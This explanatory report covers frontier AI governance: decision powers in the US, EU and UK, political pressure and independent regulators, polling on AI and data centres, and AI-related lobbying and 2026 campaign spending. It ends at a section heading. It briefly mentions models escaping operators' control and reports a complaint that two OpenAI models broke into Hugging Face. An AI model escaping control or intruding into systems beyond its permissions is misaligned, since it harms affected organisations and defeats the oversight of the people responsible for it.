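# Political pressure and institutional design in the governance of frontier AI

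## Who decides about frontier AI, and what political pressure means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the category once newer ones surpass it. A handful of companies build these models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

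The Center, a left-leaning US think tank, takes its account of the dangers from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. People may misuse a model, for example to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A model may malfunction or escape its operators' control. Wide use may also harm society, for example by destroying jobs faster than people can find new ones. The same models could raise productivity and speed up research, so holding one back has a downside too. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, quotes a description of frontier AI as a matter of national security and "also a question of democratic power".

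### The decisions in dispute

Most quarrels about governing frontier AI come down to five decisions.

- Whether to train a larger model. Training takes vast computing power, and the result may have abilities that its makers did not predict.
- How to test the model: for which dangers, by whose staff, and who sees the results.
- Whether to release it, and how widely. A company can keep a model for its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell access to the public, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall published weights.
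- Who pays for harm: the developer, the business that used the model, an insurer or the victim.
- Where companies may build data centres, the halls of computers that train and run the models and that compete with their neighbours for electricity and land.

The first four appear, under various names, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee lists ten gaps in British rules, including controls on training and on models that a company uses only internally, independent checks of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, a power to stop, and liability. Data centres are not among the ten, but they attract opposition that the other decisions rarely meet, because people who live nearby can object at a planning meeting. The people a training run may one day affect do not know that it is under way.

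### Who holds these decisions at the end of 2026

Companies decide whether to train a model and, unless a government intervenes, when to release it. McGuire wrote in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) that the leading US laboratories were withholding their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, and that this restraint was "purely voluntary".

The US executive has no statutory power to license models, but it has influenced individual releases. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.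 The order specifies that it creates no compulsory licence. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the order, which removed them from public access.

Congress could settle nearly all five decisions by statute but has not yet done so. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. One is the FRONTIER Act, a risk-based national framework that six members of both parties introduced in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that goes further. It would put a duty of care on AI firms,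 let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Any of these bills still pending in January will lapse when the Congress elected in November 2026 takes over, and its backers will have to reintroduce it.

US states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes in part that Congress copy what these laws have in common into a federal law that would override the state laws. States and localities also control most of the permits a data centre needs. McGuire reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, some of which would have halted new data centres.

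Courts decide who pays for harm where no AI-specific rule exists, and whether officials have stayed within the law. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, argued after the June order that judges would quickly stop officials who tried to require permits for models without a statute authorizing them to.

The European Union has the fullest set of published powers, which 高 (2026) goes through article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrections, fine the provider, and require the provider to take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Makers of the most advanced models must also act against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of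 human control and threats to fundamental rights (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Companies still do not need the EU's permission to begin training a model.

The UK government depends mainly on companies' consent for access to their models. In November, the Commons committee put the lack of statutory powers for such access near the top of its list. A month earlier, the government had proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

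Deciding about frontier AI can mean setting general rules or ruling on a particular release. OpenAI holds that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards. In the same document, it asks that developers keep responsibility for each deployment, and that the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommend changes without any power to approve or block deployments. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who sees only the first would probably expect elected governments to have more say over a particular release than OpenAI proposes. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in how this authority is divided.

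### What counts as political pressure

Political pressure is any attempt by voters, organised groups or movements to change a public decision by attaching a political penalty or reward to it.

Voters exert pressure through elections, though much of the effect comes earlier, when a politician who expects to lose votes changes course. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because job losses and other disruptions will have affected voters personally by then, though he concedes that the issue played no part in 2024. Organised groups, such as companies, trade unions and advocacy organisations, have staff, money and a permanent presence in the capital, so they can reward or punish a politician between elections as well as during them. Movements are more loosely organised. Their members may share little beyond a demand, and they use protests,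 boycotts and publicity to make that demand risky to ignore.

Officials also change their minds for reasons unrelated to political consequences. Expert advice works by changing what an official believes about the facts. A rough test of whether something is advice rather than pressure is whether it would still influence an official who never again had to face an election, a donor or a crowd. The same organisation often supplies both. OpenAI is giving advice, even if self-interested, when it explains how long a proper evaluation takes. It would be applying pressure if it also financed the campaigns of legislators who agreed.

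Market pressure on companies comes from customers, investors and rivals. OpenAI expects it to grow as AI speeds up AI development, because each developer will have more to lose by waiting. A company that hurries a release for this reason is responding to market pressure rather than political pressure, although its haste may well become a political issue.

Coercion takes away choice by force, threats of unlawful harm or legal command. Someone who threatens a regulator's family is coercing the regulator. The export controls of June 2026 were lawful coercion of a company by the state, assuming the Commerce Department had the authority it relied on. Political pressure, by contrast, is directed at the state. One can follow the other, as when voters press a government and the government then issues an order.

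### Delegation, independence and accountability

Legislators cannot test a model themselves, so they may delegate decisions about it. A legislature or executive delegates a decision when it transfers it to another body, with or without conditions. The EU's lawmakers delegated powers to the Commission in a published statute that lists each one. President Trump delegated the decision about which models are "covered" to the NSA director, who must consult other officials but need not publish the threshold. Nobody can delegate a power they do not hold, so a compulsory US licence would need either an existing statute or a new one, according to Just Security.

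Independence is the degree to which a body can decide without fear of dismissal, budget cuts or instructions from politicians. It comes from fixed terms, limits on the grounds for dismissal, and a budget that the government cannot cut in retaliation. People often use the word loosely. OpenAI, for example, wants CAISI to offer "independent technical advice" but also wants its director to report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet-level official. Such a body could be quite independent of the companies, but its ability to tell a president something unwelcome would depend on protections that the proposal leaves to Congress.

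Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can reward, punish or overrule the decider. It fails if either the explanation or the power to respond is missing. In the United States, the explanation has been the weaker part. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models in mid-October. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. Europe has had trouble getting information from companies. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

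Independence and accountability can coexist. A board may have to explain its decisions to a judge even if no minister can dismiss its members. A body can also have neither, if a minister can dismiss its head at will and nobody outside the government learns what it decided.

### An invented case: one model, a month before an election

Suppose a country requires approval for frontier models. A month before a national election, a company applies to release one. The regulator's staff find that the model is unusually good at discovering flaws in the software that hospitals use. They estimate a 5% chance of a serious attack if the company releases the model now, and a 1% chance if it waits three months while software makers repair the flaws. Polls show that most voters want the regulator to refuse.

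A little arithmetic helps. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing now instead of in three months, *p* the extra probability of an attack, *H* the harm such an attack would do, *V* the political gain to the decider from approving (negative if approval loses votes), and *w* the weight that the decider gives to that gain. Put everything on one scale. The decider approves if

*B* − *pH* + *wV* > 0.

The staff set *B* at 10 and *H* at 100, and *p* is 0.04, the difference between 5% and 1%. Without politics the sum is 10 − 4 = 6, and the model is released. If approval would also lose the governing party votes worth 8, a minister who gives votes full weight (*w* = 1) gets 10 − 4 − 8 = −2 and refuses, while one who gives them half weight (*w* = 0.5) gets 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and approves. Independence here means anything that pushes *w* towards zero.

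| Arrangement | Likely decision | What tips it |
|---|---|---|
| A minister decides | Refusal | The expected loss of votes |
| A board with fixed terms applies a published test | Approval | The test leaves votes out |
| A public body tests, and the company decides | Release | Sales and rivals' plans, while others bear most of the harm |
| The board decides, and parliament can overrule it | Approval, then suspension | Members of parliament face voters within weeks |

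The model and the test results are the same in every row. The minister can also be less cautious than the board. If approval gained 8 instead of losing 8, the minister would accept up to 18 percentage points of extra risk, while the board would accept at most 10.

So far the board looks better, because it responds to the danger while the minister responds to the polls. But the staff's figure for *H* was a judgement about how bad it is when hospitals close, and their training doesn't make them the right people to judge that. Suppose that voters, who are also the patients, would put the harm at 300. The sum is then 10 − 12 = −2, which means a refusal even with no weight on votes. The minister reached the same number by chasing votes. An official looking at the polls cannot easily tell whether voters are frightened by a headline or are correcting the experts about the stakes, so shutting out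 the fear also shuts out the correction.

An election also gives officeholders a motive to use their control over AI to help their own party. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other party's. In the invented case, a minister who controls access could do the same, and the voters whose pressure was supposed to discipline the minister would not know.

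Voters' views can affect decisions about a frontier model at several points. Legislators can write the public's estimate of harm into the test the regulator applies, years before any company seeks approval. A parliament can publicly overrule the regulator afterwards. Or a minister can telephone the regulator the week before the regulator votes. All three are political pressure, but they are clearly not equally good ways to make the decision. Designers of these institutions must therefore specify when and how political pressure should influence the decision, and when the rules should keep it out.

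## Public opinion: what people want and how much they care

Opinion on any issue has a direction (the side people take), an intensity (how strongly they hold the view) and a salience (how much the issue matters to them when they vote or act). Someone who feels strongly that the government should test AI models before release, but chooses a candidate entirely on taxes, has an intense opinion with little salience.

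Politicians have most reason to respond to salience, because they lose votes only when people act on their views. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 70,000 of them want a strict AI law. If 1% of these supporters would change their vote over it, a legislator who opposes the law loses 700 votes. If 10% of the 30,000 opponents would do the same, a legislator who backs the law loses 3,000. So opposing the law is safer, even though most of the district wants it. With a 70–30 split, siding with the minority is safer whenever its members are more than about 2.3 times as likely as the majority to change their vote over the issue.

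Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favour AI safety rules, is counting on voters who care intensely about the issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Was this the AI election?* (2026) that he describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". They cite gun safety and abortion as precedents, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but have single-issue blocs big enough to swing elections.

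### Safety or innovation: an experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The polling firm Dynata surveyed at least 2,000 people per country, with quotas for age, gender and education. On average, respondents in every country agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in India and South Africa.

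People can agree with that statement without giving anything up, so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages of randomly combined features. Nobody has to explain which feature they care about. Because the combinations are random, a feature that appears more often in the chosen packages must have made people more likely to choose them.

Each package here was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

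- its objective, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation;
- its authors, either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, either national or international.

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

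People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates how often they chose safety when the two were paired, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs. If the whole gap comes from the other 57%, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time in those pairs. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were smaller, at around 3 points each compared with 12 for safety over innovation.

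The countries differed much more on who should write the rules, and at what level, than on the objective.

| Country | Objective | Authors | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
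| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning to safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |

Respondents' preference for safety was about equally strong in all three fields, but their support for international rules was strongest for warfare. For the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and firms.

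Contrary to their expectations, Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-leaning respondents did not favour government rules more than right-leaning ones did. Respondents who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety. "Elite" respondents, defined as those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. They favoured government over firms more strongly than others did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. The comparison between elites and others was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the tests the researchers had planned.

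They conclude that policy in the major powers does not match what citizens want, and that the US emphasis on innovation and market-led governance is the worst match, even for Americans' preferences. The direction of opinion seems clear. But the experiment did not ask what people would give up for safety, such as earlier access to a medicine or a lead over a rival country, and none of its scenarios involved training or releasing a frontier model. Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Voters who prefer a safety law may therefore be quite content with an innovation law, and such voters put little pressure on legislators.

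### How many people vote on AI

Very few American voters named AI as their top issue in 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that in an October New York Times/Siena poll that let respondents name any issue, under 0.5% gave AI or data centres as the most important one in deciding their vote. That placed it joint 19th, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of likely voters in contested districts said AI should be Congress's top priority.

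These numbers are small, but AI had mattered to almost nobody's vote at the previous election. AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and above crime, guns and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states.

The exit polls in November seemed to contradict this. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC News's poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that about a quarter in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centres crucial. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said that a majority of voters had made data centres "a top issue". But the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said in a webinar that when the firm looked at what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

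Both results can be right, because the questions differ. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. So an issue that 56% call a major factor may still rank low for nearly all of them.

A randomised test by the pollster TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, shows how much question wording can change poll results. Just before the election, TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said data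 centres had influenced their vote. The 24-point gap comes from giving people an easy chance to say no. Lundry, who reports the test, thinks many people will credit an issue with some influence if the question is worded as though it had some.

OpenAI would presumably have welcomed the lower figure, but both halves had the same sponsor and sample, so its interest cannot easily explain the gap between them. When polls have different sponsors, the sponsors' interests could explain a difference in results. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes how rival campaign groups each gave reporters a poll before a 2026 congressional primary in New York. Each poll suggested that the group's own advertising was working, and the results were starkly different.

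Opposition to data centres also grows as they get closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in New Jersey and 65% for data centres in their own town.

More of TrueDot's respondents named higher electricity bills (23%) than harms from AI (15%) as their main worry about data centres, so this opposition should not be read as a judgement on frontier models. Some of the anger was about who gets a say, as 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

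### Which party voters trusted

Neither party had a secure lead on AI. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reported that 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. The share choosing neither was at most 33% on each of the other eleven issues. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, which is within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Republicans were 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

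Data centres favoured the Democrats more clearly. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, in a poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power. The group campaigns on the subject, so the size of the lead calls for some caution. In the CBS exit poll, which had no such sponsor, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but Republicans who opposed them still voted mainly for Republicans, because the issue did not matter enough to them to outweigh party.

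### Experts and the public

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

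The public's pessimism about AI probably does not come from unfamiliarity. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week. Sixty-four percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of the public with those of staff at Anthropic, which employed the researchers or published the paper. According to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff thought AI would be able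 to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

So the staff and the public seem to agree about what powerful AI would do to jobs but disagree about how soon it will arrive. Evidence can settle that disagreement, and will have done so by 2030. The gap Pew found is harder to close, because whether AI's effects are "positive" depends partly on what people value. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group of experts, since they chose to work on the technology and have a stake in its success.

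Although the public disagrees with experts, it trusts them more than it trusts AI companies. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for its *Public Record*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Over 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Many Americans evidently want both government involvement and expert judgement, and a poll that made them choose one would hide this.

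### Whether opinion moves policy

Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, and that belief can be out of date. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% named the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centres. By the autumn, some politicians had changed course. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, and Josh Shapiro, who won in Pennsylvania, had also grown more sceptical of data centres before election day. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, interpreted both shifts as a response to voters,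 though he told Mills's panel that he had not seen either man's private polling.

The list of candidates who lost is weaker evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 "AI boosters" among the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost. But the average Republican in Congress also leaned towards the booster side on data centres. Unless we know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, we cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of a bad year for the party.

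Political scientists have studied the general question for decades, and two well-known answers lead to different expectations for AI. Christopher Wlezien set out the first in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He supposed that people have a preferred amount of policy, *P\**, and compare it with the amount they think they have, *P*. Their demand for more is the difference:

*R* = *P\** − *P*.

Polls usually measure *R*, because they ask whether the government should do more or less. In the model, public demand for more government action leads to policy changes, which then reduce that demand. Wlezien tested this on US defence and social spending. Budgets tended to rise when the public wanted more spending, and support for further increases tended to fall when spending rose.

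In the thermostat model, demand for AI regulation is the gap between how much regulation the public wants and how much it has. If the public wants 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and has 3, demand is 4. A new law that raises regulation to 6 cuts demand to 1, even though nobody has become less worried about AI. If a serious incident then raises the preferred level to 9, demand rises to 3. The model therefore predicts that polls will show less support for new AI rules soon after Congress passes a strong law, and more if Congress does nothing while AI systems become more capable. An industry group could wrongly present the drop after a new law as evidence that the public had changed its mind about AI.

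The thermostatic model depends on people noticing what the government does. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien argue that the public reacts less to policy when several levels of government share responsibility, because it is harder to tell who has done what. This describes American AI policy fairly well, since both Washington and the states make it. The model should work better for data centres, because people can see them being built.

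Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used to represent economic elites, and scored the positions of major interest groups. The views of middle-income citizens alone predicted policy fairly well, but their effect fell to almost nothing once Gilens and Page accounted for elites and interest groups. Existing policy also had a large advantage. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

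The main criticism is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This advantage is much smaller than "almost nothing" suggests. Gilens and Page can reply that a public which wins mainly when the rich agree with it has little power of its own. The critics' figures do not fully rebut this argument, because they count which side each group's majority took but leave out how large that majority was.

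The strength of people's preferences may be what matters for AI policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites and non-elites both put safety first, so a count of majorities would show agreement, and almost any safety law would look like a win for both. If Gilens and Page are right, the law's content should still end up closer to what elites and organised interests want, which is a larger role for government than the average citizen asks for and less caution about innovation. They would also expect many popular proposals to fail simply because of a bias towards the status quo. In November, voters could bypass that obstacle on data centres through local ballot measures, but no American ballot lets them decide whether a company may release a model.

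## Organised interests: lobbying and campaign money

A proposal that most voters support can still fail if its opponents are better organised. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this happens so often. Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI firms $200 million each and give 200 million people $10 each. In total, the firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion.

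Now suppose that $10 million of lobbying would cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That would save each firm 10% of $200 million on average, or $20 million, so paying for the lobbying is worth it for one firm even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen who gave $10 to the campaign for the rule would barely change its chances, and would get the same $10 benefit if other people did the campaigning. Economists call leaving the work to others free riding, and if nearly everyone does it, there is no campaign.

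The number of firms also matters. If the same $1 billion cost fell on 500 firms, each would have $2 million at stake, and the $10 million campaign would save each only $200,000. No firm would pay for it alone, and the industry would have the same trouble organising as the public does.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members extra benefits that free riders can't get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Jack Walker offered another explanation in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), a survey of national associations which found that many citizens' groups had started with money from a patron, such as a foundation or a wealthy individual. The groups that campaign for AI safety fit Walker's account well. A few rich donors, many of them employees of AI companies, pay for a campaign that is supposed to benefit everyone.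 These groups are organised interests, as the companies are, and their donors' priorities may differ from those of the public the groups hope to protect.

### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation into four types, according to whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or are spread over many. AI policies provide examples of three types, but the fourth needs an example from outside AI.

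| | A few pay | Many pay a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics: export controls on AI chips | Client politics: an exemption from chip tariffs |
| **Many gain a little** | Entrepreneurial politics: New York's RAISE Act | Majoritarian politics: Social Security |

Export controls cost Nvidia sales in China, while American model developers gain if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips, so both sides have reason to lobby. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met senators in February 2026 to argue for the controls. Someone who thinks the controls mainly benefit national security would put them in the entrepreneurial cell instead, because that benefit is spread across the public.

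The Trump administration was reportedly planning to exempt the largest data-centre operators from new tariffs on chips. The exemption would save a few companies a great deal of money, and the lost revenue would cost each taxpayer very little, so Wilson would expect hardly any organised opposition.

The RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Wilson thought that rules that impose costs on a few powerful firms need a political entrepreneur to rouse an otherwise passive public. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the act, took that role. But according to Transformer, the text was severely weakened just before the governor signed it, apparently at the request of technology investors.

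### Lobbying works best when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain why the firms did better at that late stage. He compared the politics of corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. When voters paid little attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and had no votes to gain by opposing them. Managers did worse on executive pay, which angered voters, and business tends to lose when an issue draws public attention.

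Lobbying, or contacting officials directly to influence their decisions, is well suited to issues that get little public attention. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and political intelligence that a small congressional office could not produce itself. On this view, a company can greatly influence a bill without changing anyone's mind.

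US companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists $5.8 million for Meta, $1.9 million for Nvidia, $1.01 million for Anthropic and $920,000 for OpenAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures were company records, and Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024. These sums cover every subject a company lobbies on, so much of Meta's probably had little to do with frontier AI. They are also small next to campaign money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a single political group about 20 times what it had spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025.

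The cost of lobbying is a poor measure of its influence, however, because advising officials costs very little and can matter more than a year of advertising. Transformer cites a Bloomberg profile in which a person close to the White House said the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had "helped guide the administration" on an executive order against state AI laws.

The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 drew much more public attention. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had publicly attacked the proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it less than 24 hours later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. This is what Culpepper's theory predicts, although the attention came from organised opponents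 and the press, and hardly any voters were choosing candidates on AI in 2025.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related campaign spending in the midterms. Super PACs are US campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It took its model and one of its strategists from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*).

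By March 2026 the lead committee had disclosed raising $75.5 million, nearly all of it from three households. Transformer's *Leading the Future* attributes $25 million each to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave in their own names, though people often describe their donation as OpenAI's money.

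Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this. Federal contractors may not donate to super PACs, and Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's educational work frees other donors' money for its campaigns.

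Those other donors are mostly anonymous. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover Public First's Democratic and Republican arms, the two arms had raised $29 million by September, about $23 million of it from the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. In this respect, the safety side was less open than its opponent. But Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a watchdog's complaint that it broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

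The totals below combine Transformer's figures with those in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, and cover spending for or against federal candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state AI laws | Stronger safeguards and oversight |
| Largest known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff |
| Total spent | $38.5 million | $26.4 million |
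| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Next-largest candidate | Darline Graham, $4.8 million | Valerie Foushee, $1.6 million |

### The Bores primary and the South Carolina Senate race

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat where the Democratic primary in June mattered more than the general election. He proposed a national version of the RAISE Act with independent safety testing. Leading the Future began attacking him seven months before the primary, and by February he complained that its advertisements were playing on the television in his neighbourhood deli.

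He came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's most prominent target had lost, but the seat had not gone to an ally of the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and still lost. The primary had many candidates, and voters had plenty of reasons to prefer Lasher, so the result is poor evidence of their views on AI or of the attack advertisements' effectiveness.

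Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $2.3 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Building the Future, a new arm that the network set up to back supporters of data centres, spent another $2.5 million, which was all of its spending by Transformer's count. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The money may even have helped Andrews by making that label more convincing to voters, although nobody has shown that it did.

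Other results were mixed. Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Marques went on to lose in November, even though his district had been redrawn to favour Republicans.

### Why AI companies fund opposite sides

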